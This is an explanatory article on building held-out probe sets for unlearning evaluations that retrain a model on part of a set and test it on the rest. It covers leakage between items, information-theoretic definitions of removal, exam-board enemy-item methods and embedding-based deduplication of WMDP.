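# Building held-out probe sets whose items share no information with each other

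## What it means for test items to share no information

Researchers use held-out tests to find out what a language model already knew, or could already do, before the test began. They start with a probe set, a collection of items, each a question with its correct answer. They train the model on some of the items, called the accessible set or T, and then measure its accuracy on the rest, called the held-out set or V. Since the questions in V do not appear in T, a good score on V seems to come from somewhere other than T.

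That reasoning holds only if nothing in T helps with V. Two questions can differ in almost every word and still depend on the same fact, so a model that learns the answer to one also learns the answer to the other. Leakage between items is information in some items that helps a model answer others it could not otherwise answer.

Suppose a model knows none of the answers to ten four-option questions, and the tester puts five questions in T and five in V. Training on T teaches the model five answers that are useless for V, so it guesses on V and gets an average of 1.25 out of five right, or 25%, which is the chance level. A multiple-choice score means little unless compared with chance. The same problem arises in exams for people. According to NCSBN's *NCLEX Core Values*, a document on the American nursing licence examination, weak candidates can get 25% of items right for reasons unrelated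 to their ability.

Now suppose that T and V share a fact. An item in T asks for the capital of Australia, and an item in V asks in which city the Australian parliament meets. The model learns "Canberra" from T. It has also learned from other text that parliaments usually meet in capitals, so it answers the item in V correctly. It guesses on the other four items and gets one right on average, which brings its score to two out of five, or 40%. The tester sees a score 15 points above chance and wrongly concludes that the model could answer some of V before learning from T. With five such pairs, the same model would score 100%.

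A single pair hardly matters in a larger set (among 157 held-out items it would add about half a point), but habitually writing questions in pairs would matter a great deal. Splitting the items at random doesn't prevent the problem. If four fifths of the items go into T, a paired item in V has the other item in its pair in T about 80% of the time.

### Retraining on T

Research on unlearning has used this design most carefully. Unlearning changes a trained language model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, chosen knowledge. The forget set is the knowledge to remove, and the retain set is the knowledge to leave intact. A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning continues that training on a smaller set of chosen texts.

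The "or" in that definition matters because a model that fails a question after unlearning may have lost the answer or may only have stopped producing it, and asking the same question again will not show which. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) proposed retraining on T (RTT), a measurement that can often tell the two apart.

Their Years dataset, for example, matches major events of the 20th century with the years they happened. They divided it at random into five parts of 157 items and applied unlearning to all five, using plain sentences such as "Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975". Then they fine-tuned the unlearned model on four of the parts (628 items), rewritten as multiple-choice questions, and measured its accuracy on the fifth. They did this for two choices of the held-out part and averaged the results. They tried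 six learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights, made six passes through the four training parts at each rate, and kept the best accuracy on the held-out part. Keeping the best of many measurements slightly raises the reported accuracy, even for a model that only guesses.

Unlearning was applied to T and V alike. If it only made the model less likely to give the answers, training it to answer T should reverse that and restore the answers to V as well. Training on T can't restore the answers to V if unlearning removed them. Deeb and Roger found that most of the lost accuracy on facts from the model's original training did come back.

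Earlier tests retrained the model on the forgotten facts themselves and measured how fast it relearned them. Deeb and Roger object that such tests lack a baseline, because nobody knows how fast a model that had really lost the facts would relearn them. A tester could train on only a handful of items to avoid teaching the rest, but a handful may be too few to recover facts that are only hidden. If the items are independent, the tester can train on hundreds of them without teaching the model anything about V.

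A low score on V after RTT is weaker evidence that the facts were removed than a high score is that they remain. An unlearning method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, in which case recovering the facts in T would not help recover those in V. Deeb and Roger acknowledge this and describe RTT as a stricter test than earlier ones, but say that passing it does not guarantee that a method has removed anything.

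Other groups split their items in the same way without always requiring independence. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) retrained unlearned models on 10% or 30% of a forget set and measured accuracy on the remaining items. The two sets were disjoint, meaning that no item was in both, which a few lines of code can guarantee. Independence is much harder to secure. Feng, Xu and colleagues point out in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) that unlearning evaluations assume both properties, usually without saying so.

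### Leakage and contamination

Contamination, a separate fault from leakage, occurs when a test's items were already in the model's training data. A tester has to search the training data to find contamination, but can find leakage by comparing the test items with each other. A newly written probe set that has never been put online has no contamination, but it can still have a lot of leakage.

In an unlearning test, the model has to know the events in Years beforehand, or there would be nothing to unlearn. Earlier exposure to the facts is therefore not a fault, but leakage from T to V still spoils the test.

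Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They split several benchmarks in half, fine-tuned the language model Olmo 3 on copies of one half, and tested it on both. On MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks, exact copies raised accuracy on the copied half from 46.4% to 63.0%, while the other half reached only 48.8%. Nearly all of that gain came from contamination, because the model improved mainly on the tasks it had seen. On MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories, accuracy rose from 66.0% to 87.9% on the copied half and to 87.3% on the half the model had never trained on, so training on some puzzles taught the model to answer the others.

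The training examples probably taught a way of working rather than a set of facts, since they included worked solutions by a stronger model. That still counts as leakage if the tester wants to know what the model could do before training. Spiesberger and colleagues also tried a related set of detective puzzles. Accuracy on these stayed flat, which they take as a sign that the gain was narrow, but the evidence is weak because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on those puzzles from the start.

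### When the weights hold nothing about an answer

A claim that unlearning has removed an answer requires a definition of "removed" that does not depend on how anyone asks the question. Deeb and Roger define it with a counterfactual. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. In a world where it dated from 1949, the training texts would be different, and so would the trained weights. If the same unlearning method, applied in both worlds, removes the fact completely, nobody who inspects the two resulting sets of weights can tell which world each came from. The weights may still differ because training involves chance, but the differences do not depend on the answer.

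In symbols, let Y be the answer, θ the weights after the original training, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if and only if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For an answer with several possible values, the uncertainty, or entropy, is

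H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

with the sum running over the possible answers. If four options are equally likely, each has probability 1/4 and the entropy is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Mutual information is the entropy before looking at the weights minus the average entropy that remains afterwards. Weights that give the answer away carry 2 bits about a four-choice item. Weights that rule out two of the options, and say nothing about the other two, carry 1 bit. The WHO question has only two options, so there is at most 1 bit to remove.

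In an intermediate case, the weights might let a reader put 70% on the right option of a four-choice question and 10% on each of the others. The remaining entropy is about 1.36 bits, so the weights carry about 0.64 of the 2 bits needed to determine the answer. A model can therefore be right 70% of the time on a four-choice test with less than a third of the information needed to be right every time.

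Nobody can compute the mutual information between an answer and billions of weights, so Deeb and Roger use accuracy on V after RTT as a proxy. High accuracy shows that the mutual information is high, but accuracy near chance shows only that it is probably low, because a better method of extracting the answers might exist.

Counting bits also shows how much information a test could give a model. Feng and colleagues looked at an evaluation that searched for a string of text that would restore an unlearned model's answers when placed before each question. With the string, the model got about 55% of just under 1,300 four-choice items right. Feng and colleagues estimate that the correct answers contain roughly 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits. The string was 100 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), drawn from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so it could hold around 1,500 bits. That is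 enough for the answers, but it doesn't show that the string contained them, and they call their measure heuristic.

The same arithmetic applies to the T/V design. The answers to 628 four-choice items amount to 1,256 bits, and the answers to the 157 held-out items amount to 314. T always has room for the answers to V several times over, so the size of T can never guarantee that T taught nothing about V, and the guarantee has to come from what the items are about.

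### Facts that nobody could guess

Deeb and Roger's other definition concerns the items themselves. A set of facts is independent if no fact in it can realistically be guessed from the others and the rest of the training data. "The rest of the training data" must exclude any data that report the fact being guessed, because otherwise no published fact would qualify.

In one pair of items from Years, Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 and the arcade game Pac-Man came out in 1980. Someone who knows one date learns nothing about the other from it. The answer options also help because they are close together. For Juan Carlos they are 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978, so a rough sense of recent Spanish history doesn't rule out many of them. If they had been 1275, 1575, 1775 and 1975, any model that knew the king had been photographed could have found the answer.

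Test questions must therefore be practically impossible to guess. Deeb and Roger observe that anyone with a basic sense of historical dates can rule out a World Health Organization founded a million years ago. No unlearning method could remove that inference without also removing a lot of ordinary knowledge that belongs in the retain set. If a model answers a guessable question correctly after RTT, the score can't show whether it had hidden knowledge or made a good guess. When the model can't rule out any of the options, a guess has only a 25% chance of being correct.

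Natural facts, including the one in the Juan Carlos item, meet the requirement only approximately. Franco died in November 1975, and Juan Carlos succeeded him two days later. A model that retains the date of Franco's death and who succeeded him can infer the year of the accession, even if that year has been thoroughly removed. If T contained an item on Franco's death, it would directly teach the answer to the Juan Carlos item. Many historical events are linked in this way, so a list of major events is likely to contain some that are.

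The definition also fits recall much better than skill. The product of two numbers could not have been different, so there is no uncertainty about it for the weights to reduce, and the formula with I(U(θ), Y) has nothing to measure. Deeb and Roger accept this limit. They say their method does not cover unlearning capabilities, and give coding as a case where it would be hard to build a T and a V with low leakage.

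Another strand of research describes the same requirements in terms of training examples. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, set out two quantities from earlier work. An example's self-influence, or memorization score, is the probability that a model answers it correctly after training on the full data, minus the same probability after training on the data without that example. Cross-influence replaces the example being answered with a different one:

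xinf(i, j) = Pr[correct on j, trained on everything] − Pr[correct on j, trained on everything except i]

A good probe item has high self-influence and almost no cross-influence on other items. Its self-influence is high because a model can know the answer only by having seen the item. For four-choice items, self-influence is at most 0.75, because a model that never saw the item still guesses correctly a quarter of the time.

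Cross-influence nearly formalizes leakage between items, but it misses some leakage because it removes only one example at a time. If two items in T both reveal the answer to the same item in V, the model still answers that item correctly after either one is removed, so both cross-influences are zero. A tester needs to know the effect of T as a whole. The direct way to find it is to train a naive model, one that never learned the facts in T or V, on T and see whether its accuracy on V rises.

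Triantafillou and colleagues also distinguish "untraining", which removes the influence of particular training examples, from "unlearning", which removes everything the model learned about the matter those examples represent. Many web pages give the date of Juan Carlos's accession. After untraining on one of them, the model could still legitimately answer from the others. RTT tests for the fact, wherever the model got it, so it tests unlearning in their narrower sense.

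### Four things that "independent" can mean

Writers on testing use "independent" for at least four properties, and a set of items can have some of them without the rest.

RTT requires that fine-tuning on T not raise accuracy on V. Whether it does depends on the model and the fine-tuning recipe, and training on T may raise accuracy on V even if training on V would not raise accuracy on T. Cues unrelated to the subject can also raise accuracy. If the correct option were usually the longest one, training on T would teach the model to pick long options, and its accuracy on V would rise without it learning any relevant facts. Feng and colleagues saw a similar effect when they fine-tuned a small model on multiple-choice questions about invented authors. Its accuracy on held-out questions improved markedly, although the model was created before the authors were invented and could not have known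 about them. They attribute this to spurious correlations in the data. Each author had ten questions, so another possible cause is that some authors had questions on both sides of the split.

Whether one item can be deduced from the others is a question of logic, so the answer is the same for every model. For example, the years a bridge opened and closed determine how long it was in use. But a weak model might train on both years and never combine them, so training on T would not help it answer V even though the answer is deducible. The bias towards long options is the reverse case, because training helps even though no answer follows from any other.

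Statisticians often have a third property in mind, that errors on items are uncorrelated across models or across runs. Language models' errors are strongly correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong on a question from the HELM collection of benchmarks, they give the same answer about 60% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed an item chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Models trained on similar texts pick up similar misconceptions, whether or not one item gives information about another. The correlation affects how precise a score is and how much a second model's results add to the first's.

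People who write exams for humans have a different concern, that one question may give away the answer to another when a candidate sees both in the same sitting. They call such questions enemy items. FastTest's *Enemy Items*, a manual for test-building software, defines them as items that should not appear on the same test form, either because they address the same material or because one provides clues to another. The explainer *What are enemy items?* adds pairs of items with almost identical text.

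In test theory, enemy items violate local independence. Local independence usually means that, among candidates of equal ability, success on one item doesn't predict success on another. In *Ensuring Breadth and Depth of Knowledge on Multiple-Choice Examinations for Board Certification*, Kincaid, Moreno-Sparks and colleagues describe this assumption as a safeguard against candidates carrying a solution method from one item to the next. They warn that, without it, estimates of ability and item difficulty can look better than they are.

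Asking a language model each question in a fresh conversation easily solves the same-sitting problem. It doesn't stop information from T helping the model on V, because what the model learns from T stays in its weights. A pair of enemy items harms the T/V comparison when one is in T and the other is in V. If both are in T, the comparison is unaffected. If both are in V, the model doesn't learn either item from the other, but the pair counts as two measurements while providing little more information than one.

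The wording of a question in T can also give away the answer to another item. Suppose T asks "Which company released Pac-Man in 1980?" The answer, Namco, doesn't help with any date, but the question contains the answer to the Years item on Pac-Man. Deeb and Roger found that RTT recovered the most when they trained the model on the text of the question along with the answer. A tester who trains this way has to check the questions in T as closely as the answers.

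### Independent in pairs, dependent in threes

Comparing items two at a time does not establish that a set is independent. Let two lighthouse keepers, Ana and Ben, each work either days or nights, and let a separate coin toss decide for each. Write three items:

- Does Ana work days or nights?
- Does Ben work days or nights?
- Do Ana and Ben work the same shift?

Someone who learns that Ana works days still can't tell which shift Ben works or whether the two shifts match. Likewise, the answer to any one item gives 0 bits of information about the answer to any other. But any two answers together determine the third, so they give the full 1 bit of information about it. For example, if Ana works days and the shifts match, Ben works days.

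The same construction works for any number of facts. For example, a set could have ten items on the shifts of ten keepers and an eleventh on whether the number of night workers is odd or even. Any ten of the eleven answers are independent of each other, but together they determine the remaining one. So a check on groups of any fixed size can pass a set in which a reader could work out an answer from the others. The definition in Deeb and Roger avoids this problem because it is based on whether the missing fact can be guessed from all the others together.

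A held-out item in such a trio leaks only if both of its partners are in T, so the risk depends on the split. About 64% of held-out trio items leak when T holds four fifths of all items, and about 25% when T holds half. A larger T gives RTT more data, but it also causes a larger share of these items to leak.

### Recovery rate and its floor

Deeb and Roger report the outcome of RTT as a recovery rate:

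recovery rate = A_unlearned ÷ A_original

Each A is the share of V that a model answers correctly once it has trained on T. The original model gets the same retraining so that both models have equal practice with the question format. A lower rate means that unlearning removed more.

The scale does not start at zero. Suppose the original model scores 90% on four-choice items, and suppose unlearning has removed every trace of the answers. The unlearned model still guesses its way to 25%, and 25 ÷ 90 is about 28%. A reader who takes a recovery rate of 28% to mean that more than a quarter of the knowledge survived has misread a perfect result. Subtracting chance from both accuracies before dividing gives a scale that does start at zero, and the two scales compare like this for an original model at 90%:

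| Accuracy on V of the unlearned model after RTT | Recovery rate | Share of above-chance accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 28% | 0% |
| 45% | 50% | 31% |
| 60% | 67% | 54% |
| 79% | 88% | 83% |
| 90% | 100% | 100% |

The distortion is worst for low scores, which are the ones that would support a claim of successful removal. The rates above 88% that Deeb and Roger found for facts from the original training are high enough to mean much the same on either scale.

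The floor is the chance level divided by the original model's accuracy, so it rises with the chance level and falls as accuracy increases. For the same model, two-choice items would put the floor at 56%. With four choices and an original model that scores only 50%, the floor is 50%, leaving only half of the scale usable. Deeb and Roger wanted items on which models already do well so that they wouldn't have to teach the facts first. Using such items also keeps the floor low.

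## Removing near-duplicate questions with embeddings

The simplest leak between items is a duplicate question. For example, WMDP, a public collection of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, contains two identically worded questions about the main purpose of "iocupdate", a program in the 2014 Jeep Cherokee.

An ordinary text search finds exact copies but misses reworded ones. For example, WMDP has two questions about what "grunts" are in a program called Covenant, one with the program's name at the start of the sentence and one with it at the end. A person who compared every pair would notice the repetition, but a set of n items has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 5,312,170 for 3,260 items. In *Know thy enemy… items. And the variants, too!*, a talk on building exams, Smith, Flacco and Respecki allow 30 seconds for each pair. At that pace, one person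 would need about 21 years of full-time work. Testers therefore have a program rank the pairs by similarity, and they read only a small part of the ranking.

### Ranking the pairs and choosing a threshold

The first step is to turn every question and every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers representing the text. Developers train embedding models so that texts of similar meaning get similar lists. The second step is to compute the cosine similarity of every pair:

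cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers, and |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Let item A have the embedding (1, 0), item B (0.8, 0.6) and item C (0.28, 0.96). All three have length 1, so the similarity of A and B is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. The similarity of B and C is also 0.8, but that of A and C is only 0.28. An ordinary computer can calculate the similarities of five million pairs in seconds or minutes.

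The tester then sorts the pairs by similarity and reads down from the most similar until the pairs stop sharing facts. The tester sets the threshold somewhat below that point to leave a margin. The program deletes one item from each pair above the threshold, and the tester reads the pairs just below it. If some of those still share a fact, the tester lowers the threshold.

A similarity threshold that works for one embedding model may not work for another. Albano, Firmani and colleagues (2023), in *NLP-Based Management of Large Multiple-Choice Test Item Repositories*, looked for duplicates among 798 Italian questions on basic digital skills. They tried four embedding models on hand-picked pairs of questions about the same topic. For one pair about blockchains, two models gave similarities between 0.55 and 0.61, while the other two tended to give higher values. With a threshold of 0.65 copied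 from other work, a tester could flag that pair using one model and miss it using another. Albano and colleagues chose their threshold by plotting the distribution of similarities and reading pairs of questions.

The tester also has to decide which text to embed. Comparing questions catches the two about grunts. Comparing answers can catch two different questions that test the same fact, such as what the capital of Australia is and which city its parliament meets in, since both answers are Canberra. But answers are often short, and unrelated questions can share them. The Years dataset has 785 events from a single century, so each year is the answer to about eight of them on average. Deleting items until no two had the same answer would leave at most 100.

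### How Deeb and Roger built WMDP-Deduped

Deeb and Roger wanted to use WMDP for RTT, but many of its questions draw on the same information. They left out the 408 chemistry questions, partly for simplicity, and started from the other 3,260 (1,987 on computer security and 1,273 on biology). A keyword filter removed skill questions, which need different treatment. They then used OpenAI's embedding model text-embedding-3-large to compare the remaining questions with each other, and did the same separately for the answers. They don't specify whether a match on just one of the two was enough for deletion.

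The threshold was 0.7 for computer security and 0.6 for biology. Deeb and Roger read pairs just below these thresholds and found that they did not seem to be about the same facts. The closest remaining pairs in computer security share a topic, such as how to interpret deliberately obscured code, but ask different questions about it. The two copies of the Jeep question no longer appear together. After both filters, 785 questions remained (24% of the original number), which makes five parts of 157 questions each.

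Deeb and Roger call the filtering very aggressive and say that most of the questions it excluded were false positives, meaning questions that it should have kept. Even a tiny error rate per pair can have this effect, because every item takes part in thousands of comparisons. Suppose a program wrongly flags 0.3% of all pairs, scattered at random. Each of the 3,260 items then has about ten flagged partners. If the tester goes through the items in random order and keeps each one that has no flagged partner among those already kept, the share that survives is approximately

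ln(1 + d) ÷ d

where d is the average number of flagged partners. For d = 10 this is 24%. The match with WMDP-Deduped is a coincidence, since real flags bunch together within topics and the keyword filter accounts for some of the deletions. Still, it shows how a program can be right about 99.7% of pairs and cost the tester three quarters of the items.

For RTT, wrongly deleting an item is usually better than missing a near-duplicate pair, because the deletion reduces precision somewhat, while the missed pair can leak information from T to V. A tester can tolerate many wrong deletions when starting with 3,260 items, but not when starting with 300.

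Aggressive filtering also changes what the set measures. A question on a heavily covered topic has more neighbours, so the program is more likely to delete it, and the remaining questions will tend to test somewhat isolated facts. Unlearning may work better or worse on these facts than on those from heavily covered topics. A recovery rate measured on WMDP-Deduped therefore applies to its 785 questions, and to the rest of WMDP only if unlearning works similarly on both.

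### Deleting items or keeping clusters together

The three embeddings above form a chain. At a threshold of 0.7, A resembles B and B resembles C, but A does not resemble C. Questions can be related in the same way:

- A: Who designed the Sydney Opera House?
- B: In which country was the architect of the Sydney Opera House born?
- C: In which country was the architect Arne Jacobsen born?

A and B are about the same person, Jørn Utzon, and a model that gets his name from A may be able to answer that he was Danish. B and C are about different people but have similar wording and the same answer, Denmark. A and C have almost nothing in common. If two questions each have a similarity of at least t to a third, their similarity to each other can be as low as 2t² − 1. For a threshold of 0.7 that is −0.02, so the two questions may be unrelated.

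The number of items left depends on which ones are deleted. Suppose A and B are a close pair, and so are B and C, but A and C are not. Deleting B leaves A and C. A program that works down the list of close pairs and always deletes the first item of each will delete A because of B, then B because of C, and leave only C. Deleting both items of every close pair leaves nothing. A better rule is to delete the item that appears in the most close pairs, recount, and repeat until no close pairs remain.

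The alternative is to delete nothing and put A, B and C on the same side of the split. Albano and colleagues represent the questions as points in a graph and draw a line between every two whose similarity exceeds the threshold. All the points that can be reached from one another along lines form a connected component. If the tester assigns whole components to T or to V, no close pair is split, and every item stays in the test. The drawback is that the tester learns less from three related items in V than from three unrelated ones.

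Keeping clusters together works only if most of the links are real. False links join separate clusters, and at an average of ten random links per item, nearly the whole set becomes one component, which can't be divided between T and V. Albano and colleagues ran into a milder form of this problem when they moved from counting words to embeddings, which they expected to find more duplicates but also more false positives. They replaced connected components with communities, which are groups of questions with many links inside them and few to other groups, so one or two false links will not merge two communities.

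A stray link between communities does no harm when the goal is to tidy a question bank, but in a T/V split it may be a leak. A tester who splits by community should read each linked pair that crosses the split and delete one item wherever the link is real. With true duplicates, such as the two copies of the Jeep question, it is better to delete one in any case, because a second copy adds nothing to the measurement. Clustering makes more sense for related items that ask for different things, particularly when the set is small.

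### One fact in different words, different facts in the same words

Embeddings measure how similar two texts are in meaning, but two questions can depend on the same fact without being very similar. For example, "What is the capital of Australia?" (Canberra) and "Canberra is the capital of which country?" (Australia) depend on the same fact, but comparing the questions and answers separately may miss the pair. Embedding each question together with its answer is more likely to catch it, because both texts then contain both names.

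Shared wording causes the opposite error. Every multiple-choice item in Years opens by asking when the following event happened, which makes the items look more alike than the events are. Removing this fixed wording before embedding helps because it leaves only the text that distinguishes one fact from another, such as "Juan Carlos I becomes King of Spain" or the release of Pac-Man.

WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning, contains pairs of questions with nearly identical wording but opposite answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Sarah is a much better surgeon than Maria, and the model has to say which of them always gets the easier cases. The answer is Maria. The other question in the pair replaces "easier" with "harder", and its answer is Sarah.

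Suppose the first twin is in T and the second in V. A model that memorizes the answer to the first, "Maria", may well repeat it for the second, which differs by one word but has the opposite answer. Leakage would then lower the score. Take 100 held-out items with two options each, 80 of which have their twin in T. A model that repeats the memorized name gets those 80 wrong and, by guessing, gets half of the other 20 right, so it scores 10%, below the chance level of 50%. But a model that has learned that twins always have opposite answers gets the 80 right and scores 90%. The tester can't know in advance which effect will occur, or whether the two will partly cancel and give a score that looks normal.

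Qin and colleagues were looking for contamination and did not test this. They let four models keep writing after answering a question, to see whether the models would produce other items from the same test. All four wrote out between 12.6% and 14.4% of WinoGrande, including two that produced almost nothing from most of the other benchmarks. Qin and colleagues discount these matches as evidence of contamination, because a model that has just read one twin can write the other without having seen it before, but the matches are a direct sign of how much information the twins share.

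An embedding model should give the two surgeon questions a similarity close to 1, so comparing questions will flag them. A rule that also required the answers to match would keep both questions, since one answer is Maria and the other is Sarah. A close match between questions should therefore be enough for deletion.

Matching individual words takes less compute than embedding but produces many false links. In *SHRED*, a paper on an unlearning method of that name, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) checked whether the texts used for unlearning on WMDP contain the information its questions test. They searched the texts for words of seven or more letters from each correct answer. For computer security, 46.1% of the questions had a match. They read the first five matches, and in four of them the question and the text had only the word in common. One answer mentioned a special character in a password,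 and the matching passage, on an unrelated subject, contained the word "specially". Another question was about a memory address, and the passage was about the address of a piece of network hardware.

In the one real match, the shared word was the name of a command in a particular program, and the passage showed how to use it. This fits the general pattern that a rare word is better evidence of shared content than a common one. Hu and colleagues estimate that the answers to 10–15% of the questions could be learned from the texts, but five matches are far too few to support that estimate. With one real match in five, the 95% confidence interval for the share of real matches runs from about 0.5% to 72%. Their check also compared questions with training texts, while a tester building a probe set compares questions with each other. Chance matches like theirs would still occur in that comparison,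 since "address" and "special" are ordinary words in any set of questions about computers.

Reading pairs just below the threshold reveals few of the shared facts that embeddings miss, because a thoroughly reworded pair may rank much lower. Random checks don't help much either. If a tester reads 300 random pairs from below the threshold and finds no shared facts, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, since the upper 95% limit is by a standard rule about 3 divided by the number of pairs checked. That would be 53,000 of 5.3 million pairs, enough to give every item dozens of partners. A test on a naive model measures the combined effect of these missed pairs without anyone finding them.

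### What exam boards have measured

Exam boards have used similar programs to find enemy items, and unlike most AI researchers, they have staff who read the flagged pairs. *Identifying Enemy Item Pairs using Natural Language Processing* (2022) reports that similarity searches found previously unidentified enemy pairs in several testing programmes.

Kincaid and colleagues describe how the American Board of Obstetrics and Gynecology chose its thresholds. They first tried BERT-type language models, which compare texts by meaning, but the rankings disagreed with subject experts' judgements. They went back to comparing words, after removing ones such as "patient" and "diagnosis" that occur throughout the exam. Their main measure was the Jaccard index, the number of distinct words that two texts share divided by the number that occur in either.

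Staff then read pairs from a set of 230 items, from most to least similar. Questions in pairs with a similarity above 0.4 were alike, pairs between 0.3 and 0.4 needed an expert to judge them, and questions in pairs below 0.3 were different. Kincaid and colleagues set the threshold at 0.2 to leave room for error. Similar answer options did not reliably indicate similar content, so the researchers flagged a pair for similar options only if the questions also shared some words.

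In its first year the program compared 522,247 pairs. Staff read the 1,682 it flagged and replaced 437 items that each conflicted with at least one other. So roughly a quarter of the flagged pairs, perhaps more, were worth acting on. Nobody read the other 99.7%, so the number of enemies the program missed is unknown.

Smith and colleagues report figures on missed pairs from Ankita Agarwal's (2023) comparison of methods, which seems to have used 600 known duplicates. The best method weighted each word or short phrase by how rare it was in the question bank. It found 84.5% of the duplicates when it compared questions together with their correct answers, 80% with questions alone and 52% with answers alone. Smith and colleagues call these figures "accuracy", but they are the share of known duplicates found and don't account for false alarms. The figures still support comparing each question and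 answer as one text, as well as separately.

In another trial, Smith and colleagues ran their program on 458 items from the body that sets the American architects' licensing exam. It flagged 83 pairs for overlapping content, and 69 of these (83%) did overlap or at least deserved an expert's attention. It also flagged 82 pairs for cueing, in which one item gives away the answer to another, but only 21 of these flags (26%) were valid. Cueing is closer to what matters for T and V. A program that is good at finding questions on the same subject may be much less reliable at finding questions that help answer each other.

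People miss pairs as well. At the Project Management Institute, which certifies project managers, a reviewer and a program both searched for variants of the same item. The reviewer found 106 pairs and the program found 89, but only 21 pairs were on both lists, so together they found 174. If the two searches were independent, there would be about 450 pairs in total (106 × 89 ÷ 21). This estimate is rough and tends to be too high, because a person and a word-counting program notice different things, which reduces the overlap. Even so, neither search was close to complete, since the reviewer missed at least 68 pairs and the program missed at least 85.

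Incomplete human labels can also make a program look less accurate than it is. Swygert and Micir (2022), in *Implementing Artificial Intelligence Solutions for Common Test Development Challenges*, describe a program at the US National Board of Medical Examiners that learned from pairs already labelled as enemies. In seven runs, reviewers checked 700 pairs that the program had flagged but the labels did not list as enemies. Under the old labels, all 700 would count as mistakes, but the reviewers judged 666 of them (95%) to be enemies. They also checked 146 labelled enemies that the program had missed and decided that 40 were not enemies. Anyone measuring a duplicate filter's accuracy should have people reread the pairs on which the filter and the labels disagree before counting errors in either.

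### When to add a language-model judge

A language model can read two items and judge whether one helps with the other, which is closer to what the tester wants to know than how similar they are. The most relevant recent evidence is indirect. Huang, Zhang and Chang (2026), in *A Dual-Dimensional LLM Framework for Automated Item Incidental Content Similarity Analysis*, had Claude Sonnet 4 rate how similar each pair of 36 statements from a questionnaire about close relationships was in sentence form, wording, theme and tone. They compared the ratings with the answers of 35,278 people, looking for pairs of statements that violated local independence, meaning that their answers were still correlated after a statistical model had accounted for the trait being measured.

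The language model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the leftover correlations, compared with 0.06 for cosine similarity. But Huang and colleagues computed cosine similarity from word counts, which treat "obstacle" and "impediment" as unrelated, as a good embedding model would not, so the result doesn't show that a language model beats embeddings. The language model also had the cosine scores as input for some of its ratings. The questionnaire was designed to measure two traits, anxiety and avoidance, but the statistical model seems to have had only one, so part of the 0.50 may come from the language model identifying which statements belong to which trait. The statements are also about feelings, so they have no correct answers that one item could leak to another.

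The main reason to use a judge when building probe sets is therefore that embeddings have known faults. A judge is most useful when an aggressive threshold would delete more items than the test can spare, because it can distinguish two questions about the same fact from two that merely sound alike. It also helps when many items share a topic or wording, or when cueing is likely. If enough items remain after applying the aggressive threshold, as they did for Deeb and Roger, a judge adds less, although it could still be used to find reworded pairs below the threshold.

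The tester should start with embeddings because comparing every pair with them takes little compute. The tester can then pass each item's 20 nearest neighbours to the judge, which for 3,260 items makes at most 65,200 pairs, or about 1.2% of the total. The neighbours should be found by comparing questions, answers and the two combined, since each comparison finds pairs that the others miss. The judge will not check pairs that none of these comparisons ranks highly.

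A language model asked whether two items are similar may repeat the embeddings' errors. It is better to ask whether someone who had just learned the answer to the first item would be more likely to answer the second correctly, or more likely to get it wrong, and then to ask the same with the items reversed. Asking about wrong answers is meant to catch twins like the two surgeon questions. Before relying on the model's verdicts, the tester should compare them with people's verdicts on a few hundred pairs from different parts of the ranking. Even a perfect judge would pass the three questions about the lighthouse keepers, because it sees only two items at a time.

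## Removing templated skill questions

Items that share no facts can still leak information about each other if the same procedure answers them all. For example, the question "A program sets x to 3, adds 2 to it four times and prints x. What is the output?" (answer 11) is a template that yields 1,620 items if the starting number runs from 1 to 20, the amount added from 1 to 9 and the number of repetitions from 2 to 10. A model trained on fifty of them may learn to multiply the amount by the repetitions and add the starting number, which would let it answer the other 1,570. Unrelated facts don't leak in this way, since a model that has learned fifty strangers' birthdays still has to guess the fifty-first.

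A high score on V after RTT could then mean either that the unlearned model kept the skill or that it learned the skill from T. Removing near-duplicates doesn't rule out the second explanation, because the same calculation can also appear as a story about someone who has 3 coins and earns 2 a day for four days.

As with the lighthouse keepers' shifts, checking skill items in pairs can miss a leak. Suppose T contains two items about an invented operation, "zorp 3 = 11" and "zorp 5 = 17", and V asks for zorp 10. If the solver knows only that zorp multiplies a number by one constant and then adds another, neither item alone determines the answer. Together they show that zorp multiplies by 3 and adds 2, so the answer is 32.

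One way to tell a skill question from a fact question is to change a detail. If someone who knows the method can work out the new answer, the question tests a skill. They can work out that starting the program at 4 instead of 3 gives 12, but if a question about the king of Spain is changed to ask about the king of Sweden, they have to look up the answer. Some questions require both a fact and a skill. Python rounds 2.5 to 2 because it rounds halves to the nearest even number, and a model that learns this rule from one item can also round 4.5. Such an item can stay if no other item in the set depends on the rule.

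### The keyword filter on WMDP

Deeb and Roger removed skill questions from WMDP because such questions reuse templates and rely on similar facts. They searched for phrases common in these questions, such as "What is the output", and deleted the matches. Two of their example skill questions ask which arguments will make a short function return a particular number. Neither opens with "What is the output", so catching them requires searching for other phrases.

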